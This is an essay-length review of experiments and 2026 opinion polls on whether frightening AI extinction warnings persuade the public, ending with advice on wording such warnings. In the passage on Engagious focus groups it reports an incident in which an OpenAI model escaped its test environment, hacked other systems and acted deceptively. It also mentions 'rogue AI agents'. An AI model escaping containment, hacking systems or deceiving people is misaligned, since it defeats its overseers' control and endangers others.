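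Belief in the risk rose most after the fear article, less after the mixed one and least after the hope one. When people rated the existential risk from AI on a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group and 9% of the fear group chose "extremely high". If the four groups were the same size, those percentages represent about 6 and 27 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 percentage points. The fear article also reduced the share choosing "extremely low" to a third of the share in the control group.

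All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. An experiment with groups of 300 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, so this one would probably have missed a real difference of 0.1 in either direction. But the fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

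Johanna measured intended action by asking whether people would look for more information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both strengthened these intentions a little, but no one checked whether the conversations took place.

The articles differed in more than their emotional tone, so we can't conclude that fear works for a pause and hope works for regulation. The hope article described ways to reduce the risk, which is information about response efficacy, and its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work. Readers also found the fear article less credible. Either difference could have held back support for regulation in the fear group, even if nobody was too frightened to think about it.

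Johanna also found that people who felt more fear were more likely to support both policies. But as with the climate "doom and gloom" text, people who already worry are likely both to find an article frightening and to want regulation. There was also only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the writing could explain the results. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, having tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

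### Beliefs before and after reading

Several other studies asked people for their views before and after showing them a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, describes one in its *Paper Summary*. In that 2023 study, Alexia Georgiadis showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch participants. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

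The study had no control group, so some of the increase may reflect people's guesses about what the researchers wanted. Someone who is asked the same question again after watching a video called "LAST WARNING" can easily guess which way the answer is supposed to move. Georgiadis also measured the share of people who, after seeing each item, ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64%, but it doesn't account for people who moved AI down their list, so it would be above zero even if people had answered at random.

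Wilson reports a pilot study with an even weaker design. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures rely on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, and participants could easily say the material had persuaded them even if it hadn't.

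In a more recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. They also had a separate group of 97 Americans read a frightening text, mainly to check that reading could change people's views at all. This "Doomsday" packet contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

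After reading it, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data would be if views had changed than if they had not, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

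The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after people read the packets, although they repeated the same question about society. If the second set of testing questions tended to draw less confident answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. The researchers could have addressed this by comparing the Doomsday group's change with that of the 718 people who read the other packets and answered the same questions, but the published factor of 37 comes from the Doomsday group alone.

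The study found inconclusive evidence that the Doomsday excerpts changed opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to an extinction warning. It didn't ask about policies or actions. The excerpts differed from the other packets in both content and tone, because Hou and colleagues left them unedited and chose neutral explanatory articles for the rest. The study can therefore show that a text about AI's dangers changes some opinions, but not that fear causes the change.

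### Headlines tested against a control group

The largest experiments tested a different concern, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines.

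Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Differences in style are therefore a less likely explanation for their results than for the Oxford study's, though the headlines still differed in subject and may have differed in credibility.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the scale's length. That increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The headlines probably strengthened belief in the risk, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

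Headlines about existential risks from AI did not reliably reduce concern about its immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the earlier one. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

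In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second they asked about support for AI policies. The petition could have shown whether the headlines led people to act, but their article reports results only for beliefs.

### An audience that chose to come

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*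 (2026).

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumps 20 points once enough people near the middle move from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

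People who said they had known less about the subject moved further.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who had just heard several surprising arguments might well have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would make the pattern look stronger than it was. Also, the drop among experts is based on two people.

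On policy, the survey asked only whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Agreeing with that statement is a much weaker commitment than supporting a particular law, and the survey did not measure action.

The missing control group is a lesser problem, because little else is likely to have changed people's views of AI during one hour in a lecture hall. The event probably caused most of the change. Some of the change may have been politeness towards the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The results may also depend on who stayed to answer, since 40 people who completed the first survey do not appear in the matched results, and they may have been less impressed.

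Self-selection matters more, especially for the dispute about fear. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, and their median estimate before the event was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. People who avoid frightening messages would have stayed at home. The event shows that a very dire message can persuade people who are willing to hear it, but it can't show how many people such a message drives away.

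### From belief to policy

A warning can convince people that AI is dangerous without changing what they want governments to do. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested this in a survey of 1,936 Americans in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some participants read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Others read that it could improve lives, read both statements, or read neither.

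Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it altogether, and the researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4. The group that read only the warning averaged 2.41, compared with 2.50 for the group that read neither sentence. The difference of about 0.1 standard deviations was not significant, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of support of about 0.2 to almost no change. A single sentence may be too little to change anyone's support much.

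The experiment also showed each sentence either without a picture or with pictures of virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly-looking robots, or menacing film characters such as the Terminator. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with the film characters. If the four groups that saw the warning were about the same size, the other three must have averaged about 2.47, so the frightening pictures seem to have strengthened the warning's effect by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That estimate is probably too high, because 2.22 was the lowest of 16 group averages, and the lowest of many averages is usually low partly by chance. Still, there is no sign in these results that a more frightening presentation backfired.

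*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small controlled test of a much more alarming text. Participants read a scenario in which a national security team regards a development in AI as a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommends a military strike. They then estimated how likely various events were in the next 100 years. They put the chance that the United States and China would both pause AI development at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group, and the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39%. Taken together, the differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

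These are predictions about governments, and someone can expect a pause without wanting one. The readers' own choices were less peaceful, with 38% authorising the strike. The control group had no scenario, so the test can't show how much the alarming text contributed to that figure. Still, frightened readers may support whichever remedy a message offers, including a dangerous one.

### Which topics move people to act

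*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) seems to be the study most damaging to the case for extinction warnings. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this for 15 rounds. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six.

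The method, maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it stops people from rating everything highly, but it can't show whether any message works. If all 18 messages would persuade some people to sign a petition, but the ones about jobs would persuade slightly more, the extinction messages could still finish last. The study had no control group and no petition to sign. It measured what people found compelling when they compared messages side by side, which people rarely do outside a survey.

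The study also compared topics rather than levels of fear. A message about losing a job differs from one about extinction in how likely the harm seems, when it might happen and whether it has happened to anyone before. To learn whether extinction messages are too frightening, the researchers would have had to compare milder and harsher versions of them.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death. Their results give this explanation only mixed support, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in large numbers, ranked above those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Their suggestion that people struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives fits the ranking better, as does the possibility that people simply don't believe the messages.

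Which message people prefer may not predict whether they act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they seldom connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Frightening or just hard to believe?

In the Oxford study, the most frightening article was less credible than the hopeful one. If that is typical, a harsh AI warning could fail because readers don't believe it. Higbee similarly suggested that a more frightening message makes the harm seem less likely.

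Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. Field randomly assigned each person one of four readings: a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies; or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

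Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario did no better or worse than the other texts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a comparison between two texts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations, larger than almost any effect in this literature. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether the scenario worked.

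The experts found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. Some objected strongly to what they read, and one dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the texts differed in their arguments, authors and age as well as in how dramatic they were, and a calmer text by a less respected author might have done no better than the scenario.

The second study is by Engagious, a company that tests political messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI as they heard them. The first script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing,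 but conservatives did not.

Between the two rounds, the full details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Engagious found that people who might earlier have dismissed the catastrophic risks as fearmongering now took them seriously, and many were horrified.

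If this is right, horror and persuasion rose together once people had a reason to believe the danger was real. In that case, a writer whose frightening draft fails to persuade should look for better evidence before toning it down. But the support for this is weak. The company spoke to a small number of people in groups, where one person's reaction can influence the rest, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising.

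Engagious also reports that people in the first round supported six specific policies, such as requiring AI companies to report worrying incidents, whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. People may not need to believe in the risk to support at least these policies.

### Why none of this locates a threshold

The Oxford experiment comes closest to having three levels of fear, if the hope article counts as mild, the mixed article as moderate and the fear article as harsh. Belief in the risk rose with each level, as the linear hypothesis predicts, but support for regulation was highest after the hope article. The more frightening articles were also less hopeful, and the fear article was less credible than the hope article, so fear, hope or credibility could explain the differences between articles.

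Bingaman and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing graded vividness, because it kept the warning the same while varying the picture among four kinds. But the researchers didn't measure how frightening people found each picture, and a photograph of Siri differs from a picture of the Terminator in more than how frightening it is. With roughly 120 people for each combination of text and picture, the experiment also would have missed most differences smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations.

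Participants in most of these studies also had little chance to avoid the message. In Hou and colleagues' study, people took a comprehension test after each article, and the researchers excluded those who scored below seven out of nine. That is sensible for measuring how a text affects people who read it. But someone who finds a warning unbearable on their phone can scroll past it, and supporters of the inverted U expect this sort of defensive avoidance from very frightened people.

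### An experiment that could find one

A better experiment would present a single claim in several ways. For example, every version could say that an AI beyond human control might release a virus that nobody survives. The sentences below are invented examples of how the wording could vary.

| Version | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Mild | The virus would spread worldwide, and there would be no survivors. |
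| Moderate | Hospitals would fill within days, and then the doctors would fall ill too. |
| Harsh | You would hear your neighbours coughing, then hear nothing from their side of the wall. |
| Extreme | You would be holding your child's hand when she stopped breathing. |

A fifth group would read something unrelated of the same length, so that researchers could tell whether any version backfired.

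All four warnings should give the same probability, cite the same experts, be the same length and end with the same paragraph asking people to contact their representative in support of a particular law. Several writers should each write all four, because any single text has its own quirks. If persuasion peaked at the moderate version for only one writer, the likely cause would be something about that writer's harsh version rather than harshness in general.

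A pilot study would need to confirm that each version frightens people more than the one before, and should also check whether the versions are equally believable. If readers doubt the extreme version more, the writers could revise it, perhaps by adding a real incident. If revision doesn't help, researchers could still learn whether harsher warnings persuade fewer people, but not whether fear or disbelief was responsible.

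In the main experiment, participants should rate their fear after the description of the danger and again at the end, and rate the text's credibility. They should be able to stop reading at any time and still be paid, and the analysis should include those who stop. Researchers would ask about belief in the risk and support for the law immediately afterwards. A month later, in what looks like a separate survey, they would ask again and offer participants a chance to send a real message to a legislator, which would measure behaviour without relying on self-reports.

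The sample has to be large because the differences are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.1, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568, or about 1,570 people per group. Five groups would require 7,850 people. If only 70% of them answer the survey a month later, the researchers would have to recruit about 11,200. That is slightly more than the total in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, and about a fifth of the number in the 63-country climate tournament.

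Groups of 1,570 people would also be large enough to study an action that few people take, such as writing to a legislator. If 5% of those who read the moderate version did so, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 3% among those who read the extreme version.

To show an inverted U, an experiment must detect both a rise in persuasion up to some version of the message and a fall after it. If the chance of detecting each is 80%, the chance of detecting both is only about two thirds. Groups of about 2,100 people would raise the chance of detecting each to 90% and of detecting both to more than 80%. Allowing for dropouts, the experiment would need to recruit about 15,000 people in total.

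A plateau would also be easier to recognise than in the health experiments with three levels of fear. If two versions turned out equally persuasive in groups of 1,570, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.07 to 0.07. That would rule out a gain or loss as small as 0.1, which the 21 health samples could not do.

To also test whether efficacy moves the threshold, researchers would need a second set of texts that gave people less reason to think the law would work. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 3,140 people per group, twice as many as detecting a simple difference of 0.1, so it might be better to run this as a separate experiment with only the moderate and extreme versions.

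Even an experiment this large could miss a threshold if a page of text can't frighten readers enough to reach it, but the fear ratings would at least show how much of the range of fear the experiment had covered.

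## Opinion polls before and after the AI extinction warnings of September 2026

Nobody has run such an experiment, but warnings in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone reached far more people than any study had. In polls over the following weeks, most Americans said they were concerned about AI and wanted limits on it. Nothing in the results suggests that the public as a whole turned away from the warnings. But pollsters had asked few of the same questions earlier in the year, so it is hard to tell how much, if at all, the warnings changed people's views.

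### The warnings

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning that everyone could die by the end of the decade appeared in headlines such as *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

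*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

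It is unclear how many people read the warnings. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, whereas Hopkins gives 104 million views. A view count can include repeat views, people who scrolled past and people outside the United States, so far fewer Americans may have read them.

### What Americans told pollsters that month

Public First ran the first of these polls for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon's post. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. When asked to choose, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted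 to continue because of the benefits.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll doesn't support Landymore's title, though, because it measured how big people thought the risk was, not how afraid they felt, and people can call a risk significant without being afraid of it.

On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

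Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Together that is 77%, compared with the 48% who supported a pause in Politico's poll, so support for limits depends a good deal on which limits the pollster offers.

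The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

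### What each hypothesis predicts

Before the September warnings, some Americans had probably never heard that AI could kill everyone. They resemble the students in the flu example who got no leaflet, so all three hypotheses predict that the warnings would make them more concerned. Others had heard milder warnings for years, so the September warnings raised their fear from medium to high. For them, the linear hypothesis predicts more concern and more support for limits, the plateau hypothesis predicts no change, and the inverted-U hypothesis predicts a fall.

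A national rise in concern would fit all three hypotheses, since nobody knows how many people belonged to each group. A large fall would be more informative, because it could happen only if the warnings had put off many people.

If people stopped believing the warnings, a poll would show more of them calling the risk small. A poll that asked only about beliefs could miss avoidance, because people might stop reading about AI without changing their beliefs. In the Politico poll, disbelief was a minority view. It found that 22% saw little or no risk and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders meant them. But the poll had no earlier figures to show whether disbelief was growing.

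### Questions that look alike

Polls from different firms do not necessarily show a trend when arranged by date. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov survey found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, 63% told Politico's pollster that the risk was at least moderate.

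Differences in the questions are a much more likely explanation for these poll results than changes in opinion. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can reasonably call it a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. If the polls were comparable, about half the people who expected disaster would have changed their minds by early summer, and then more than a third of the country would have become worried by mid-September.

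Two polls with nearly the same wording don't reliably show whether opinion on the speed of AI changed between February and September 2026, because many more people were unsure in the first. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 63 / 84 = 75%, which would imply an 11-point swing in favour of AI by September. Nobody knows what those respondents would have answered if they had felt obliged to pick a speed.

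YouGov found 71% saying "too fast" in a poll of 9–11 May, and a few weeks later YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figure was lower, at 54%, but the two firms use different questions and panels, so the gap doesn't establish that Republicans had become less worried, whether because President Trump dismissed the warnings or for another reason.

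Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Because the surveys asked different questions, the finding doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. But the comparison doesn't show whether the September warnings changed opinion.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

A few pollsters have asked the same question more than once.

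| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
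| The same, conservatives | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |

The April 2025 figure comes from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which reported an 11% increase by March 2026, presumably meaning 11 percentage points.

Only the Quinnipiac question was clearly asked both before and after the September warnings, and the answers hardly changed. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be more than 4 points, so the apparent 2-point drop could really be a small rise or a somewhat larger fall. The question was also about daily life, while Coxon was talking about extinction. Someone could find a chatbot useful every day and still come to fear future systems.

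YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will wipe out humanity, which is much closer to the subject of the warnings. In 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The later figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which appeared around the time of the September warnings, but the interviews may have taken place before them. YouGov had also already found an increase in concern between March 2025 and a later poll that year.

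The figures for conservatives are weak evidence against backfire. Warnings about AI became more common and more dire over those three years, and conservatives were about as concerned at the end as at the beginning. They may have ignored the warnings, or the warnings may have offset something else that was making them less concerned.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) provides the most direct sign that concern rose after Coxon's post. In its poll of 18–21 September for the Economist, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Together with Quinnipiac's flat result, these findings are consistent with either no change or a rise in concern, and make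 a large fall unlikely.

It is harder to tell whether support for limits on AI changed, because none of these repeated questions asked about policy. Quinnipiac found 86% support for safety standards, but support may have been about the same in the spring. Participants in Engagious's summer focus groups supported several AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which is some reason to think that much of the support existed before the warnings.

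### From concern to action

People can agree with a warning and do nothing about it. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, about 93% (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two. Jain writes in the title that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, since people may care about an issue that isn't in their top two. The poll took place three months before Coxon resigned.

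Some worried people may see nothing useful to do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up the film *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's terms, he combines high threat with low efficacy. Voting offers people like him little help. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults trusted neither, and the rest gave neither party a clear lead. The November midterm results would therefore be a poor measure of how many people acted on their fear.

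AI use is no better a measure. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it worsened, and 21% of adults told AP-NORC that they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. This doesn't show that their concern is shallow, because one person giving up a chatbot would do about as little to prevent extinction as one student giving up flying would do to prevent climate change.

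Donations and calls to legislators would be better evidence, especially if someone had counted them daily. A congressional office that logs its calls by subject could compare the week before 8 September with the week after, and a sudden jump would be hard to attribute to a slow change in opinion. Protests can be counted too, but a single protest is weak evidence of a trend. Ortutay and Sanders' story appeared with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety.

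### Why the polls can't isolate the warnings

Even a large effect on readers can be too small to see in a national poll. Suppose a quarter of adults read one of the warnings, and concern among them rose from 50% to 58%. If nobody else changed, national concern would rise by 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for one poll, so it is about 4.1 points for the change between two polls (2.9 × √2). To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point rise or fall, a pollster would need to survey about 9,800 people each time, and more after allowing for weighting. YouGov's 2023 survey was large enough, but most polls are not.

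If concern did rise, several things besides the extinction warnings could also explain it. AI companies kept releasing models, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", which had alarmed people before Coxon resigned. Worry about jobs was also growing. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. There was no comparable country without the extinction warnings to show what would have happened anyway.

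Comparing people who read the warnings with people who didn't would not isolate the warnings' effect, because people who follow AI closely enough to read Coxon's post probably also read about the rogue agents. If, for example, concern rose from 60% to 70% among readers and from 40% to 43% among everyone else, some of the 7-point difference between the two increases may be due to the news about the agents. A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would allow a better comparison, between people interviewed just before the post and people interviewed just after it.

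A national average can also hide a minority who became less concerned. If 12 people in every 100 become more concerned and 7 become less concerned, an ordinary poll shows only the net rise of 5 points. Pollsters can find the 7 only by interviewing the same people again. In June and July, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 people it had first interviewed in February and March. Asking them the same questions after September would show who had become less concerned. Some people change their answers between interviews for no particular reason, but the two earlier rounds would show how common that is. Annenberg would still have to ask those who became less concerned what they had read, because either a frightening post or a politician's dismissal of it could have that effect.

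## How dire AI extinction warnings should be

People who write AI extinction warnings have to choose their words before a study isolates the effect of fear, and research on other dangers leaves most of those choices open. Several also depend more on honesty and credibility than on how much fear an audience can tolerate.

### What a writer can change

A warning can be dire in at least six ways. One is severity, which extinction already sets at its maximum. The writer can still choose what probability to state, how certain to sound, how soon the danger might arrive, how vividly to describe it and what tone to take. These three invented warnings differ in all five.

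| Strength | Warning |
|---|---|
| Restrained | Advanced AI could one day kill everyone. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. |
| Forceful | Advanced AI could kill everyone within ten years. A senior researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance above 10%. Would you board a plane with those odds? |
| Extreme | AI will kill everyone by 2030. You will hear your children struggling to breathe, and nobody will come. |

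Probability, certainty and nearness are claims that a writer can get wrong, while vividness and tone are mostly presentation. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could endorse the forceful version. The extreme version goes far beyond that estimate because it replaces "could" with "will" and treats the ten-year period as a deadline.

The probability of extinction is easy to confuse with how certain someone is of that probability. Two researchers may both say 10%, one after years of work on the question and the other because it seems a reasonable guess. Only the first has much reason to sound sure of the estimate.

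A near date makes a warning more frightening but also easier to discredit. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an AI killing almost everyone in mid-2030. Its authors described 2027 as their most likely year. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out that 2027 was by then about six weeks away. Since the killing happens in 2030, 2027 must refer to an earlier step. Pinker also mentions that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, a distinction headlines rarely make.

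Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years a 10% chance. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that the event comes later, and the chance that it has already happened doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. A writer who leads with 2027 gives sceptics an easy target a year or two later.

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about people repeating Jacob Coxon's warning as a date and dropping his "could". Even if AI has dangerous capabilities by 2030, separate arguments are needed to show that someone will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that everyone will die by then.

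### What each curve would recommend

If persuasion keeps rising with fear, a writer should warn as forcefully as they honestly can. A writer who accepts Hubinger's estimate would then use the forceful version. Only a writer who was sure of both the outcome and the date could use the extreme version.

If more fear stops persuading more people past some point, then how dire a warning is beyond that point should depend on accuracy and credibility. A deathbed scene that persuades nobody new isn't worth including if it makes some readers doubt the rest of the warning.

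If persuasion follows an inverted U, a writer whose draft is past the peak should tone it down. But nobody knows where the peak would be for AI warnings, so a writer can't tell whether a draft has passed it. The hypothesis also doesn't specify what to cut. A writer could remove the struggling children without changing the claim, but removing the 10% figure would withhold something readers may want to know.

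The within-person curve suggests restructuring warnings so that they raise fear and then relieve it by giving readers something to do. An AI warning can ask readers to write to their representative, but it can't honestly promise that the letter will keep them safe. It could explain what a particular law would do and who already supports it, which gives readers some hope without overstating their power.

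The experiments with three levels of fear don't settle which advice to follow. Their confidence interval for the effect of high fear compared with moderate fear runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the average recipient of the high-fear message could end up anywhere from about the 37th to the 59th percentile of the moderate-fear group. The 50th percentile would mean no difference.

That range is for the average across experiments. The results varied so much that the range for a single new message is much wider, roughly the 9th to the 89th percentile, or the 23rd to the 81st without the doubtful tetanus sample. A campaigner who replaces a moderate draft with a harsher one could therefore end up with a much more or much less persuasive message, and can't tell which without testing both.

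### Stating the danger at full strength

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging people to say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and take it less seriously. He describes a dinner at which people worried about AI would tell an elected official only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

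In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for not leading with lesser harms. People can tell when someone is arguing for a concern they privately consider secondary. Frank talk about superintelligence gets a better reception. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop companies building superintelligence. And there may be no time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

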